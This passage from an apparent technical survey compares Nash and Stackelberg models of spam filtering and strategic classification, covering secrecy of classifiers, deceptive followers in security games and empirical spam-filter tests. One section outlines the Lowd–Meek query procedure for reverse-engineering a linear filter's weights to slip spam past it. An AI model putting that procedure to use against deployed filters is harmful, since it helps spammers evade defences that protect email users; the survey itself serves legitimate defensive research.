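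The regression example depends on a predictor without a constant term. Everyone shifts by the same vector, so a constant could cancel the shift completely, and both orders would give the same result. Zrnic and colleagues' other theorem is more robust because it concerns logistic regression in which only people with negative labels can shift their features, and a constant cannot undo that. Here too, neither side does worse when the learner follows.

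They also simulated the logistic model with 100 artificial data points. With a budget of 2 and 10 or 50 percent of the labels positive, both sides had lower losses when the learner followed. With 90 percent positive labels, or with a budget of 1, the order of moves made no difference in the long run. When they replaced the budget with a quadratic penalty for shifting, both sides still preferred the learner to follow if the penalty was small.

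The penalised one-email game also has a quadratic editing cost, and in that game both players prefer the learner to lead. The type of editing cost alone therefore doesn't determine which order is better. A provider would have to compute both equilibria, or try both update speeds, before deciding how often to retrain.

Fast retraining also requires correct labels for the new messages within hours, and the spam that arrives before each update still does harm. A spammer who changes templates faster than the provider can collect labels is the follower again, however often the provider retrains.

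### When a larger model class hurts

In ordinary machine learning with unlimited data, a learner cannot do worse by choosing from a larger class of models. Handina and Mazumdar show that this remains true when the learner moves first. The attacker responds to each of the old models as before, so the learner can still commit to the model it would have chosen from the smaller class.

At a Nash equilibrium, a larger class can increase the learner's loss. A provider that has only the lenient filter from the earlier table has a loss of 2, because the attacker does not rewrite its messages. If the provider also acquires the strict filter, then at the only equilibrium it uses that filter, the attacker rewrites its messages, and the provider's loss is 3. This happens because the attacker now expects the strict filter and the provider cannot commit to not using it.

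The one-email game shows the same effect. If the learner's software cannot produce a weight above 0.411, and the attacker knows this, the Nash equilibrium of the restricted game is $w\approx0.411$ and $x'\approx0.855$. The learner would prefer a larger weight, but the known limit on the model class binds it as a commitment would, so it gets the Stackelberg cost of 0.583 even though the players move simultaneously.

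Handina and Mazumdar claim that such a restriction exists whenever the Nash equilibrium is not Pareto optimal, meaning that some other pair of choices lowers the learner's cost without raising the attacker's. They assume that the costs are smooth and convex, that a further condition makes the equilibrium unique, and that the attacker's response varies with the learner's choice. In their proof, the direct term is zero at the equilibrium, so if the interaction term is nonzero, a small step in the right direction lowers the learner's cost. The learner then removes every model that it would otherwise switch to from the new point.

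The claim is false as stated when the attacker controls more than one number. The proof treats the interaction term as nonzero because it is the product of two nonzero factors, but the product of a nonzero matrix and a nonzero vector can be zero. Suppose the attacker chooses $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the costs are

$$C_L=\tfrac12w^2+e_2,\qquad C_A=\tfrac12(e_1-w)^2+\tfrac12e_2^2+w .$$

At the unique Nash equilibrium, $w$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are all zero, and so is each player's loss. Both players would be better off at $w=e_1=-0.5$ and $e_2=-0.9$. But the attacker always responds with $e_2=0$, so the learner's loss is $\tfrac12w^2$ under any restriction, which is never below 0. The learner's choice changes only $e_1$, which doesn't affect its loss. The theorem needs the further assumption that the interaction term itself is not zero.

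Having more models to choose from can also hurt a learner who moves second. In one of Handina and Mazumdar's examples, the true relationship is linear, and the learner can use either a linear regression or one with an added bell-shaped feature. The model class with the added feature is larger, so it fits at least as well for any given shift in the data. But its loss is higher in equilibrium because the attacker chooses a different shift against it.

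In a zero-sum game, a larger model class cannot raise the learner's smallest possible loss against any given attack, so it never hurts the learner, whoever moves first. A company that treats its attackers as pure opponents would see no reason to restrict its models, even if a simpler filter would give real spammers less reason to disguise their messages.

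## What each side must know about the other

An email provider must know what it costs spammers to disguise their messages to predict whether a simpler filter would give them less reason to do so. The spammers can respond to the simpler filter only if they find out about it. Many papers assume both conditions and call this full information or common knowledge, but either can hold without the other. Rios Insua and colleagues point out that an attacker who sees the filter does not need to know the learner's costs, whereas a learner who commits first must know the attacker's.

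| Model | What the attacker must know | What the learner must know |
|---|---|---|
| **Simultaneous (Nash)** | The learner's costs, options and training data, but not the filter | The attacker's costs and options |
| **Stackelberg** | The filter, but not the learner's costs | The attacker's costs and options |
| **Pessimistic Stackelberg** | The filter, but not the learner's costs | The attacker's costs and options, but not how it breaks ties |
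| **Zero-sum, learner leads** | The filter, though the learner's guarantee holds without this | The attacker's options; the model takes its costs to be the opposite of the learner's |

The simultaneous model still requires the attacker to know the learner's costs and training data, which a provider is hardly more likely to publish than its filter. The zero-sum model requires the learner to know the least about the attacker. Its guarantee also holds against an attacker who knows nothing, because no attack can do more damage than the worst possible one.

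### Finding out about a filter by querying it

Rios Insua and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, which they consider rare except among insiders. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows part of the system, for example the training data but not the algorithm. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and watch the results. They liken black-box attacks to simultaneous play, but the comparison fits only an attacker who sends no queries, since the attacker learns something from each reply about a filter that the learner has already fixed.

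In 2005 Lowd and Meek studied an attacker who can submit messages and see whether the classifier blocks them, and they proved that linear classifiers are vulnerable to it. The reason is easy to see when features can take any value. Suppose the filter blocks a message if $w^{\top}x>b$, and the attacker has one message that gets through and one that does not. It can then proceed as follows:

1. Test the message halfway between the two, and keep the half of the interval in which the outcome changes. After 20 tests, the attacker knows a point on the filter's boundary to within a millionth of the original distance.
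2. Raise one feature by a fixed amount, and search in the same way for the change in a reference feature that brings the message back to the boundary. The two changes give the ratio of the two weights.
3. Repeat this for every other feature.

An attacker needs about 20,000 test messages to copy a filter with 1,000 features. The copy does not reveal the overall size of the weights $w$, but an attacker that cares only about delivery does not need it, because multiplying $w$ and $b$ by the same positive number changes no decision. Such an attacker can also stop much earlier, since it needs only one small edit that works, not a complete copy of the filter. Real words are either present or absent, which makes the search coarser, and a provider can limit the number of tests from each account, but these obstacles slow the attacker down without stopping it.

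### The price of opacity

An attacker who has seen only a few decisions responds to an estimate of the classifier. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study this case with examples such as credit scoring, where the people being scored try to learn the secret rule and game it. They define the **price of opacity** as the difference in prediction error between a secret and a published classifier, when the learner has designed both to withstand gaming:

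$$\text{price of opacity}=\text{error when secret}-\text{error when published}.$$

A positive price means secrecy hurts the learner. Suppose, for example, that credit scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and applicants with a true score of at least 50 repay their loans. Anyone will raise their reported score by up to 10 points if they think this will get them a loan, so the bank lends only to applicants with reported scores of 60 or above. If it publishes the rule, everyone with a true score of at least 50 reaches 60 and nobody else does, so the bank makes no errors.

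Now suppose the bank keeps the rule secret and applicants estimate the threshold at 57. Those with true scores between 50 and 57 raise their scores only to 57, and those between 57 and 60 think they already qualify. The bank rejects them all, although they would have repaid, and its error is 10 percent. If applicants estimate 63 instead, those between 50 and 53 think they can't reach the threshold and don't try, and the error is 3 percent.

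Ghalme and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a positive price and recommend transparency when it holds. Simple counting shows how such a condition can arise if the learner uses the same classifier in both cases. Let $e$ be its error when published, and let $E$ be the share of people who get a different decision because they respond to an estimate. With two possible decisions, each change either creates an error or corrects one. At most a share $e$ can be corrections, so at least $E-e$ are new errors, and

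$$\text{price of opacity}\;\ge\;(E-e)-e\;=\;E-2e .$$

Secrecy therefore hurts whenever $E>2e$. A good robust classifier has a small $e$, so secrecy can be harmful even when few applicants are misled.

Secrecy can instead reduce error when the classifier ignores gaming. If the bank sets its threshold at 50 and publishes it, applicants between 40 and 50 raise their scores and get loans they won't repay, so the error is 10 percent. If the bank keeps the threshold secret and applicants guess 47, nobody who games raises their score enough to get a loan, and the error is zero.

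Secrecy hurt the bank because its robust rule relied on creditworthy applicants knowing how far to move. Honest email senders seldom edit their messages to suit a filter. If only spammers edit, and the filter has a single threshold on a single feature, a wrong estimate never gets more spam delivered. A spammer who underestimates the necessary edit fails, and one who overestimates it edits more than needed or gives up. Secrecy can still hurt a provider when edited spam does more damage than unedited spam, as in the example of the strict and lenient filters.

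### A prior over the attacker's costs

Since a learner seldom knows the attacker's costs, it can instead assign probabilities to them. Let $\gamma$ stand for the unknown price of editing, $q$ for the learner's prior distribution over it, and $B_\gamma(w)$ for the best response of an attacker with that price. The learner then chooses

$$\min_w\ \mathbb E_{\gamma\sim q}\big[C_L\big(w,B_\gamma(w)\big)\big].$$

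In Bishop and colleagues' game with a single email and no penalty on the weight, the prediction after the attack is $w/(1+w^2/\gamma)$ and the true value is 1. Suppose the learner thinks $\gamma=1$ and $\gamma=4$ are equally likely. The table gives its loss for three weights.

| Weight | Loss if $\gamma=1$ | Loss if $\gamma=4$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, best for $\gamma=1$ | 0.250 | 0.040 | 0.145 |
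| 1.21, best for the prior | 0.259 | 0.013 | 0.136 |
| 2, best for $\gamma=4$ | 0.360 | 0.000 | 0.180 |

Using the prior gives a compromise that is never the best choice but is always close to it. The learner does worse by 0.11 here if it wrongly assumes that editing data is hard for the attacker, and by 0.04 if it wrongly assumes that editing is easy.

The prior covers different unknowns in different papers. In *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (2021), the learner does not know how much the attacker cares about each individual prediction. The learner picks one weight vector, while the attacker's strategy specifies an altered data set for every possible set of priorities. *Playing to Learn Better* (2020) describes a repeated game in which the learner represents its uncertainty about the attacker as a set of possible types. The attacker chooses how strongly to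 alter each query, and the learner chooses which of several classifiers answers it.

*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) lets the learner use any classifier against an attacker with an unknown objective. With only 10 yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 possible messages and $2^{1024}$ ways to classify them, which is too many to search. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that threshold classifiers with few parameters describe all the equilibria of this game. This lets them compute classifiers that are guaranteed to be approximately optimal, and learn online with a total loss that does not depend on the number of possible messages.

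### Adversarial risk analysis

The standard equilibrium for games with unknown types, which John Harsanyi introduced in the 1960s, requires a common prior. Both players must hold the same beliefs about the possible types, and each must know that the other does. Rios Insua and colleagues consider this as unrealistic in security as knowing the costs outright. Their alternative, adversarial risk analysis, advises only the learner and uses only the learner's beliefs. For a learner who commits first, it works like this:

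1. Describe the attacker's decision problem, with a probability distribution for each cost or belief that the learner does not know.
2. Draw many possible attackers from these distributions, and compute each one's best response to a given filter.
3. Treat the frequency of each response as its probability, and average the learner's loss over the responses.
4. Choose the filter with the lowest average loss.

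When the attacker sees the filter, this is the same calculation as with the prior over $\gamma$. The attacker has nothing to guess, so it doesn't matter whether it shares the learner's prior. In simultaneous play, the attacker acts on its beliefs about the filter, so the learner needs beliefs about those beliefs, and then about what the attacker thinks the learner believes. Rios Insua and colleagues stop this regress at the level where the learner has no more information, and use an uninformative distribution there. Choosing that level is a judgement that can't be checked within the method.

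They applied the approach to spam, using a method called ACRA. It replaces the known edits in Dalvi and colleagues' formula with uncertain ones, weighting each original message $x$ by the probability that the attacker turns it into $x'$:

$$P(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_x P(x\to x'\mid\text{spam})\,P(x\mid\text{spam}).$$

In the test where an attacker adds one innocent word to each spam message, ACRA had an accuracy of 0.919, higher than naive Bayes had even without an attack. ACRA missed 18 percent of the spam, while naive Bayes under attack missed half. Rios Insua and colleagues suggest that allowing for an attacker also reduces overfitting. They do not report how ACRA performs when the learner's beliefs about the attacker are badly wrong. The method needs an explicit model of how likely each message is, and the naive Bayes model they use ignores correlations between words.

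### What knowing the costs is worth: an experiment with wine

Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, compared a learner who knows the attacker's costs with one who ignores the attacker. Their data contain 11 measured indicators and a quality score from 0 to 10 for each of 4,898 white wines. In their scenario, one producer predicts quality from the indicators, and a rival tampers with the indicators to push every prediction towards 0. Both players have squared losses, as in Bishop and colleagues' model. The parameter $c_d$, which is the same for every wine, sets how much the rival cares about the predictions relative to the cost of tampering.

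The unprepared learner used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The prepared learner took 350 steps to solve the Stackelberg game, unrolling 100 steps of the attack. Each trained on two thirds of the wines. The attacker then saw each learner's weights and altered the remaining third.

With $c_d$ near zero, the attacker changed almost nothing, and ridge regression and the Stackelberg learner had the same error. As $c_d$ grew, ridge regression's error rose, while the Stackelberg learner's error stayed almost constant. Training took 132 seconds on average, and runs from 20 random starting points all converged within 150 steps, even though the attacker controlled about 36,000 numbers.

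The squared-loss formula suggests why the prepared learner did so well. Because every target is 0 and $c_d$ is the same for every wine, the attack divides each prediction by the same number, $1+c_d\|w\|^2$. Suppose $c_d=0.16$ and the best predictor without an attack has $\|w\|=1$. The attack then turns a prediction of 6 into about 5.2. If the learner multiplies its weights by 1.25, the attack divides the larger predictions by 1.25, and the prediction returns to 6. Scaling the weights can undo the attack completely as long as $c_d\|w\|^2$ is at most one quarter for the original weights.

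The right correction depends on the attacker's costs, $c_d$. If the rival never attacks, the learner with the larger weights still rates the same wine 7.5. Naveiro and Ríos Insua gave their learner the exact value of $c_d$, so their experiment measures the benefit of knowing the attacker's costs but not the harm of misjudging them. They leave the Bayesian version of the game to future work.

### Learning the costs from the attacker's responses

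A learner who can observe the attacker may be able to infer what it needs to know about the attacker. For example, suppose the provider applies the strict filter to a random share $p$ of messages and the lenient filter to the rest, but doesn't know that the attacker rewrites its messages only when $p$ exceeds one half. The provider can find this threshold by committing to the midpoint of the possible range, seeing whether the attacker rewrites, and repeating with the half that must contain the threshold. Ten trials locate it to within 0.001. Researchers have published algorithms of this kind for general Stackelberg games since 2009.

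Finding the best model to commit to takes more information than retraining does. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a learner can confirm that a model is stable by checking that it is the best fit to the data that results from deploying it. To confirm that a model is the best commitment, the learner must also know how the data would respond to every other model.

The search also assumes that the attacker responds honestly. Suppose the attacker pretends that its switching point is 0.01 by rewriting its messages whenever $p$ is higher. The provider then settles on $p=0.01$, which raises its loss from 1.50 to 1.99 and lowers the attacker's loss from 2.50 to 1.03.

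Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, analyse this kind of deception in security games, where a leader spreads guards over targets. In their example, the leader has one guard for two targets and loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on target A and 1 from a successful attack on target B. The leader's best commitment is to guard A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. The attacker is then indifferent between the targets and is assumed to attack A, so the leader's expected loss is 0.25 and the attacker's expected gain is 0.75. If the attacker behaves as though A were worth only 1, the leader learns to guard each target half the time. The attacker still attacks A, but its expected gain rises to 1.5 and the leader's expected loss rises to 0.5.

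Guarding both targets equally is the leader's minimax strategy, which it could have computed without knowing anything about the attacker. Gan and colleagues prove that in these security games it is always optimal for the attacker to steer the leader to a minimax strategy. They don't count what the attacker loses through the deception while the leader is still learning, and they assume that the attacker continues the deception afterwards. An attacker who stopped could gain more for a while, but the leader would notice.

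In general Stackelberg games with finitely many actions, the follower has more choice. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, prove that by faking its preferences, a follower can induce any outcome that gives the leader at least as much as the leader can guarantee itself against every opponent. They also show how to compute these false preferences efficiently. In one of their games, with suitable numbers, the leader gets 0.9 and the follower 0.1 if the follower is honest, but by lying the follower can get 1 and leave the leader with 0. The provider with two filters can guarantee itself a cost of at most 3, so the attacker could push the provider's cost up to 3. The attacker has no reason to do so, because it does best when the provider uses the lenient filter, at a cost to the provider of about 2.

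A follower needs to know the leader's payoffs to plan such a deception, but Chen and colleagues show that starting without this knowledge is only a weak obstacle. Their follower reports one false set of preferences after another and checks which commitments are optimal for the leader in response. The number of reports it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The method works only if the leader treats each report as coming from a new follower, as an online platform might when one person opens many accounts.

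### Making deception unprofitable

As a remedy, Gan and colleagues have the leader commit in advance to a policy, a rule for how it will act on whatever it learns. In the example with one guard, suppose the leader guards B slightly less than half the time whenever the two targets seem equally valuable to the attacker. An attacker who pretends to value them equally must now attack B to keep up the pretense. It gains about 0.5, less than the 0.75 it would have gained by behaving honestly.

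One measure of a policy is the leader's payoff as a share of what the leader would get from an honest attacker, in the worst case over attacker types. For security games with a finite list of types, an efficient algorithm finds the best policy, under which every type does best by being honest. Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general Stackelberg games. When the list of types is infinite or unknown, a proposed heuristic randomises which of the attacker's equally good responses the leader encourages, so that a deceiver can't count on the one it wants.

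These policies were tested on randomly generated games, typically with 50 targets, 10 guards and 100 attacker types. Ignoring the deception usually reduced the leader's payoff very little. The loss became large when the games included one more type, an attacker whose interests are exactly opposed to the leader's, because every other type could then imitate it. The best policy recovered most of this loss, and sometimes nearly all of it.

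In spam filtering, a spammer who pretends to have other preferences gives up profit now to get a more lenient filter later. If there are many independent spammers, they all benefit from the lenient filter, but each loses profit from its own pretence, which weakens the incentive to deceive. Deception is a greater danger when one operator sends most of the spam, or when the provider fits a separate model to each sender.

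### Regret when the attacker's type is unknown

Recent work on learning in Stackelberg games measures success by regret, the leader's total extra loss compared with a leader who knew in each round which follower it faced:

$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[L_t(w_t)-\min_w L_t(w)\Big].$$

Here $L_t(w)$ is the loss in round $t$ if the leader commits to $w$ and that round's follower responds. If regret grows like $\sqrt T$, the extra loss over 10,000 rounds is about 100, or 0.01 per round, and the extra loss per round keeps shrinking as $T$ grows. If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the extra loss per round does not shrink.

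Balcan and colleagues (2026) start from a 2024 result that regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$, when both players see some context before each round and an adversary chooses both the contexts and the follower types. The leader can avoid this if either the contexts or the types come from a fixed distribution. Balcan and colleagues instead allow arbitrary contexts but assume that some rule links each context to a type, and that the leader knows a class of rules containing the right one. Their measure of complexity, which determines the best possible regret, can be finite even when no learner could predict the types with a limited number of mistakes.

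Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2025) relaxed earlier assumptions about a single unknown follower, including how it breaks ties, and revised the estimates of how many observations the leader needs. A 2026 paper improves the regret bounds for a leader who gets only limited feedback after each round.

These results weaken the assumption of known costs but do not remove it. In Balcan and colleagues' model, the leader knows how every type of follower on a finite list would respond, and it learns the follower's true type after each round. The guarantee does not cover a spammer whose type is not on the list. It also does not cover one who pretends to be another type, because followers in the model always give their true best response.

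### Which assumption fails more gracefully

Wrongly assuming that the attacker knows the filter usually does less harm than wrongly assuming that the attacker doesn't. In a zero-sum game, a learner who overestimates the attacker's knowledge loses no more than it planned for. In the one-email game with a penalty on the weight, if the attacker cannot see the filter, the learner loses only 0.013 more with the Stackelberg filter than with the Nash filter. The harm can be larger when a rule relies on honest people responding to it, as in the example of the bank with the secret threshold.

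Misjudging the attacker's costs can do much more damage when the attacker chooses between separate options. Suppose the leader with one guard believes that target A is worth 3 to the attacker, but the true value is 2.9. With A guarded three quarters of the time, attacking A yields 0.725 and attacking B yields 0.75. The attacker therefore chooses B, and the leader loses 0.75 instead of 0.25, which is more than the 0.5 it would have lost by ignoring the attacker's preferences. Birmpas and colleagues' lower limit on the leader's payoff does not apply here, because it assumes a follower who acts consistently with the preferences the leader has learned. In games with smooth costs, such as the single email with an uncertain $\gamma$, an error of this size would have little effect.

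An attacker who does not know the filter has a reason to query it, which moves the game closer to what the learner assumed. But if the learner has misjudged the attacker's costs, the attacker may prefer to leave the mistake uncorrected, or to encourage it.

This comparison is based on proofs, small examples and simulated games, not on the behaviour of real attackers, but it suggests where a learner should be cautious. The leader with one guard could protect A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. If its estimate is right, it would lose 0.30 instead of 0.25, but the attacker would keep choosing A as long as it values A at 2.34 or more.

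## Evidence from spam filters and other real data

In 2011 Brückner and Scheffer trained spam filters on old email and tested them on email that arrived later, sometimes by several years. They used four collections, each sorted by date.

| Collection | Contents | Emails | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Mail from an email service provider | 169,612 | June 2007 to April 2010 |
| Mailing lists | Public lists, plus spam from a trap address | 128,117 | April 1999 to May 2006 |
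| Private | The researchers' own mail and newsletters | 108,178 | August 2005 to March 2010 |
| TREC 2007 | A public test collection from NIST | 75,496 | About three months in 2007 |

In each collection, the 4,000 oldest messages formed the training pool. Brückner and Scheffer drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the pool, trained every method on those 400, and repeated this 20 times. They divided the rest of the mail into 20 consecutive periods and measured how well the filters did in each.

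The score was the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked messages that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter blocks). A method won a comparison with another method in a given period if its score was significantly higher in a paired t-test at the 5 percent level. With four collections and 20 periods, each pair of methods was compared 80 times.

### Wins and losses in 2011

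Each cell of the table shows the row method's wins and then its losses against the column method. SVM stands for support vector machine, and "invariances" is the worst-case version by Teo and colleagues. The three Stackelberg models differ in the loss they assume for the attacker.

| | SVM | Logistic regression | Invariances | Stackelberg, worst-case | Stackelberg, linear | Stackelberg, logistic | Nash logistic |
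|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stackelberg, logistic** | 69:6 | 57:5 | 30:18 | 48:9 | 23:10 | – | 16:14 |
| **Stackelberg, linear** | 54:6 | 48:6 | 23:20 | 46:17 | – | 10:23 | 17:33 |
| **Stackelberg, worst-case** | 50:8 | 29:0 | 10:39 | – | 17:46 | 9:48 | 2:57 |
| **Nash logistic** | 72:0 | 72:0 | 40:6 | 57:2 | 33:17 | 14:16 | – |

The filters that allowed for an attacker did much better than the ordinary ones, but the order of moves made little difference. The Stackelberg model with logistic loss and Nash logistic regression use the same losses for both players. The Stackelberg model did significantly better in 16 periods and significantly worse in 14, with no significant difference in the other 50. With linear loss, the Stackelberg model did significantly better than Nash logistic regression in 17 periods and significantly worse in 33.

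Brückner and Scheffer point out that the logistic Stackelberg model had more wins than losses against every other method. But Nash logistic regression had the better record against the five methods that both faced, with 274 wins and 25 losses, compared with 227 wins and 48 losses for the Stackelberg model.

The 80 comparisons are also weaker evidence than they seem. Each collection used the same 20 filters for every period, and neighbouring periods contain similar mail, so a method that does well in one period will probably do well in the next. The t-test measures how much the scores depend on which 400 messages the filter trained on, not how much they would vary with a different history of spam. The experiment contains only four such histories.

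On TREC 2007, most methods did about equally well. Brückner and Scheffer believe this is because the mail hardly changed over such a short period, so there was little change for the game models to predict. They also varied the number of training messages from 50 to 3,200 on the provider's mail. The linear and logistic Stackelberg models outperformed the ordinary methods most when training data were scarce. With more data, their lead shrank and the difference in computing time grew.

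At the lowest transformation cost, $\rho_A=4$, the attacker in the logistic model added an average of 14.6 words to each spam message and deleted 17.6, compared with 1.4 and 1.6 for each legitimate message. At $\rho_A=64$, the averages for spam fell to 7.1 and 8.7, while those for legitimate mail did not change. Brückner and Scheffer did not compare these predicted edits with changes that real spammers made.

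### The Nash experiments of 2012

Brückner and colleagues used the same four collections in 2012 to test Nash logistic regression and the Nash support vector machine. They did not include a Stackelberg model, so these experiments do not compare Nash and Stackelberg models.

Brückner and colleagues tested whether a provider can estimate the attacker's transformation cost from old mail. They trained on the oldest 2,000 messages, tuned the settings on the next 2,000 and tested on the rest. The learner's penalty, $\rho_L$, was fairly easy to choose this way. The attacker's $\rho_A$ had almost no effect on the F-measure in the tuning data, although the settings mattered much more on the later mail. They concluded that $\rho_A$ is difficult to estimate without labelled mail from the future, and fixed it at 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash support vector machine in all four collections.

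This finding also casts doubt on how Brückner and Scheffer tuned their settings in 2011. They used cross-validation within the 400 training messages, which all came from the same early period. If mail from a slightly later period provides little information about $\rho_A$, mail from the same period is unlikely to provide more.

Brückner and colleagues then simulated an attacker that plays the Nash equilibrium. The learner and the attacker each got a separate sample of 400 messages, and the attacker altered its sample as the equilibrium prescribes. The table gives the average F-measure over 100 repetitions.

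| Collection | No attack: ordinary logistic regression | No attack: Nash | Attack: ordinary logistic regression | Attack: Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The Nash filter was better under attack in every collection, but on the provider's mail its F-measure was 0.033 lower without an attack and only 0.013 higher with one. A provider that wants the highest expected F-measure should use the Nash filter there only if it thinks the chance of such an attack is above about 72 percent. On the mailing lists, a chance of about 14 percent would be enough. The Nash support vector machine showed a similar pattern, with a smaller loss on the provider's mail without an attack (0.955 to 0.939).

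The simulation cannot test whether real attackers behave as the Nash model assumes, because its attacker minimises exactly the cost function in that model. It also gives a poor estimate of how much harm an attacker could do to ordinary logistic regression, because the equilibrium edits are a best response to a Nash filter. An attacker who had seen the ordinary filter would have chosen different edits.

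On real later mail, scored in 20 periods as before, Nash logistic regression beat ordinary logistic regression 59 to 5, and the Nash support vector machine beat the ordinary one 65 to 2. The Nash support vector machine also beat a support vector machine with the same smooth trigonometric loss but no attacker, 74 to 2, which rules out the change of loss as the reason for the improvement. It beat Nash logistic regression 30 to 22.

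All these counts are harder to interpret because two of the ordinary filters swapped ranks between the 2011 and 2012 papers. Logistic regression beat the support vector machine 44:6 in the first but lost to it 40:2 in the second. Both papers list the same numbers of emails and words, so tuning probably caused the reversal. If so, it could also account for part of the game models' lead over both methods.

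The edits predicted in 2012 do not track how much the mail changed either. Nash logistic regression predicted 15.0 added and 11.4 deleted words per spam message for TREC 2007, where mail hardly changed, but only 8.6 and 10.9 for the mailing lists, which cover seven years. This is unsurprising when $\rho_A$ has the same value everywhere, but it means the predictions do not estimate what spammers in each collection did.

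### Email and fake reviews from later years

In 2024 Benfield and colleagues compared their pessimistic model with ordinary logistic regression and the 2011 Stackelberg model. They used 68,338 emails from NIST collections (1993 to 2007) and about 3.2 million genuine and fake Amazon reviews of mobile phones and accessories (1998 to 2014). They recorded which of the 1,000 most common words each item contained, trained the models on the earliest 2,000 items in each data set, and tested them on the rest year by year.

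They replaced the F-measure because it ignores how much legitimate mail gets through. Suppose a filter blocks everything and 80 of 100 messages are spam. Its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 1, so its F-measure is a respectable 0.89. Their alternative is

$$P_4=\frac{4\,TP\cdot TN}{4\,TP\cdot TN+(TP+TN)(FP+FN)},$$

where $TP$ is the number of spam messages blocked, $TN$ of legitimate messages delivered, $FP$ of legitimate messages blocked and $FN$ of spam messages delivered. The filter that blocks everything has $TN=0$ and so scores zero.

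Ordinary logistic regression got steadily worse on later email. On reviews, it started poorly in 2004 and then declined more slowly. The pessimistic model was generally worse than logistic regression on email up to 2001 and did better only in later years. Benfield and colleagues expected the weaker early results, because the artificial spam they had added to the training data did not resemble the spam of the time.

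Whether the pessimistic model beats the 2011 model depends on how much artificial data the attacker contributes. The experiments used seven amounts, from 5 to 25 percent of the spam or fake reviews in the training set. On email, the pessimistic model beat the 2011 model in every year from 2003 on for at least one amount. On reviews, the 2011 model won from 2004 to 2006 for all seven amounts. The pessimistic model matched or beat it from 2007 on for at least one amount, and beat it for all seven from 2012 to 2014.

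Winning with at least one of seven settings is weak evidence that a model is better. If all seven versions and the 2011 model were equally good and their scores varied independently, the best of the seven would beat the 2011 model in seven years out of eight on average. The scores of similar filters do not vary independently, so the advantage of having seven attempts is smaller, but a provider still can't choose the setting by looking at next year's mail. The reviews from 2012 to 2014 are the best evidence for the pessimistic model because the result there does not depend on which setting is chosen. On both data sets the smallest amounts, 5 and 7.5 percent, usually did best, so they are a sensible default for a provider.

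The 2025 test of restricted manipulation has the same weakness. Benfield and colleagues represented each email or review by 512 numbers from BERT and again trained on the earliest 2,000 items. They tried twelve settings, letting the attacker alter 1, 2, 5 or 10 messages under each of three similarity thresholds. Their main comparison uses the filter that did best in each test year. With that selection, the restricted model beat ordinary logistic regression in every year on both data sets. The 2011 model beat logistic regression in several of the email years but was less successful on reviews.

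Their results from 100 random starting points are more informative because they show a typical filter instead of the best one. These results give the Euclidean distance, over all the test years, between the yearly $P_4$ scores of the restricted model and those of ordinary logistic regression. With a threshold of 0.999, the distance was 0.0068 when the attacker could alter one message and 0.0214 when it could alter ten. The difference in any single year can't be larger than this distance, so a typical restricted filter scored within about two points out of 100 of logistic regression. In some years it scored lower. Much of the clear advantage in the main comparison must come from choosing the best filter after the fact.

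Cao and colleagues also tested their single-loop method on spam classification in 2025 and describe its overall performance as competitive. Tests that move a filter from one email collection to another help show whether it works on unfamiliar mail. They provide weaker evidence about attackers, because two collections can differ in their recipients, dates and how the spam was collected, even if no spammer ever reacted to a filter.

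### Simulated attacks on wine scores and house prices

For regression, Benfield and colleagues had no record of real manipulation, so they simulated it. They used the 4,898 wines from Naveiro and Ríos Insua's experiment and a second data set with six features and the sale price for each of 414 houses. They trained on 80 percent of each data set and altered a tenth of the remaining examples. Each simulated attacker wanted a prediction two standard deviations above the true value. The cosine similarity between its altered features and the originals had to be at or above a threshold drawn at random between 0.8 and 1.

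The baselines were ordinary linear regression and a version of the 2011 Stackelberg model with squared losses. The pessimistic model had its lowest error on both data sets when its own similarity threshold was 0.95. The model's attacker controlled one training example in the best result on the wine data and two in the best result on the house data, where 13 to 23 worked about as well. When the attacker controlled many more, the error rose to roughly that of linear regression. The best number was again identified from the test data.

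The attack is also flawed. In the formula for the altered test data, the attacker responds to an initial set of weights, not to the weights of the predictor under test. In the paper on restricted manipulation, the initial weights came from an ordinary classifier. If Benfield and colleagues did the same here, they tested the pessimistic model against an attack designed for linear regression. A fair test would let the attacker respond to each predictor separately. This matters especially for a Stackelberg model, which is designed to anticipate the response to its own weights.

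They also used the model to look for vulnerable features. In the wine data, the attacker changed residual sugar the most and chlorides very little. In the housing data, it changed the distance to the nearest station the most, and the transaction date and longitude the least. They interpret a small change as a sign of vulnerability, since it was enough to fool the predictor. But an attacker also leaves a feature alone if changing it achieves nothing. It would not change a feature with a weight of zero, so this measure would rank that feature as the most vulnerable. Telling the two cases apart would require multiplying each change by the feature's weight to see how much it moved the prediction.

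### What old mail can and can't show

The tests on later email are the strongest evidence for these models, because the models did not generate the test data. They show that filters that account for an attacker often keep working longer than ordinary ones, but not that they do so because they predict how spammers respond.

Email changes as new products appear, mailing lists take up new subjects, and new spammers who write differently replace old ones. Some changes are certainly attempts to get past filters, but no sender in these collections is known to have responded to the filters in the experiments. Researchers trained those filters afterwards, on a few hundred or a few thousand messages, and never put them into service.

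One defense of the tests is that spammers were responding to other filters of the time, which probably relied on many of the same telltale words, so edits against one filter would resemble edits against another. This resemblance is plausible for crude features such as drug names, but less plausible for the small differences in weights that separate a Nash filter from a Stackelberg filter.

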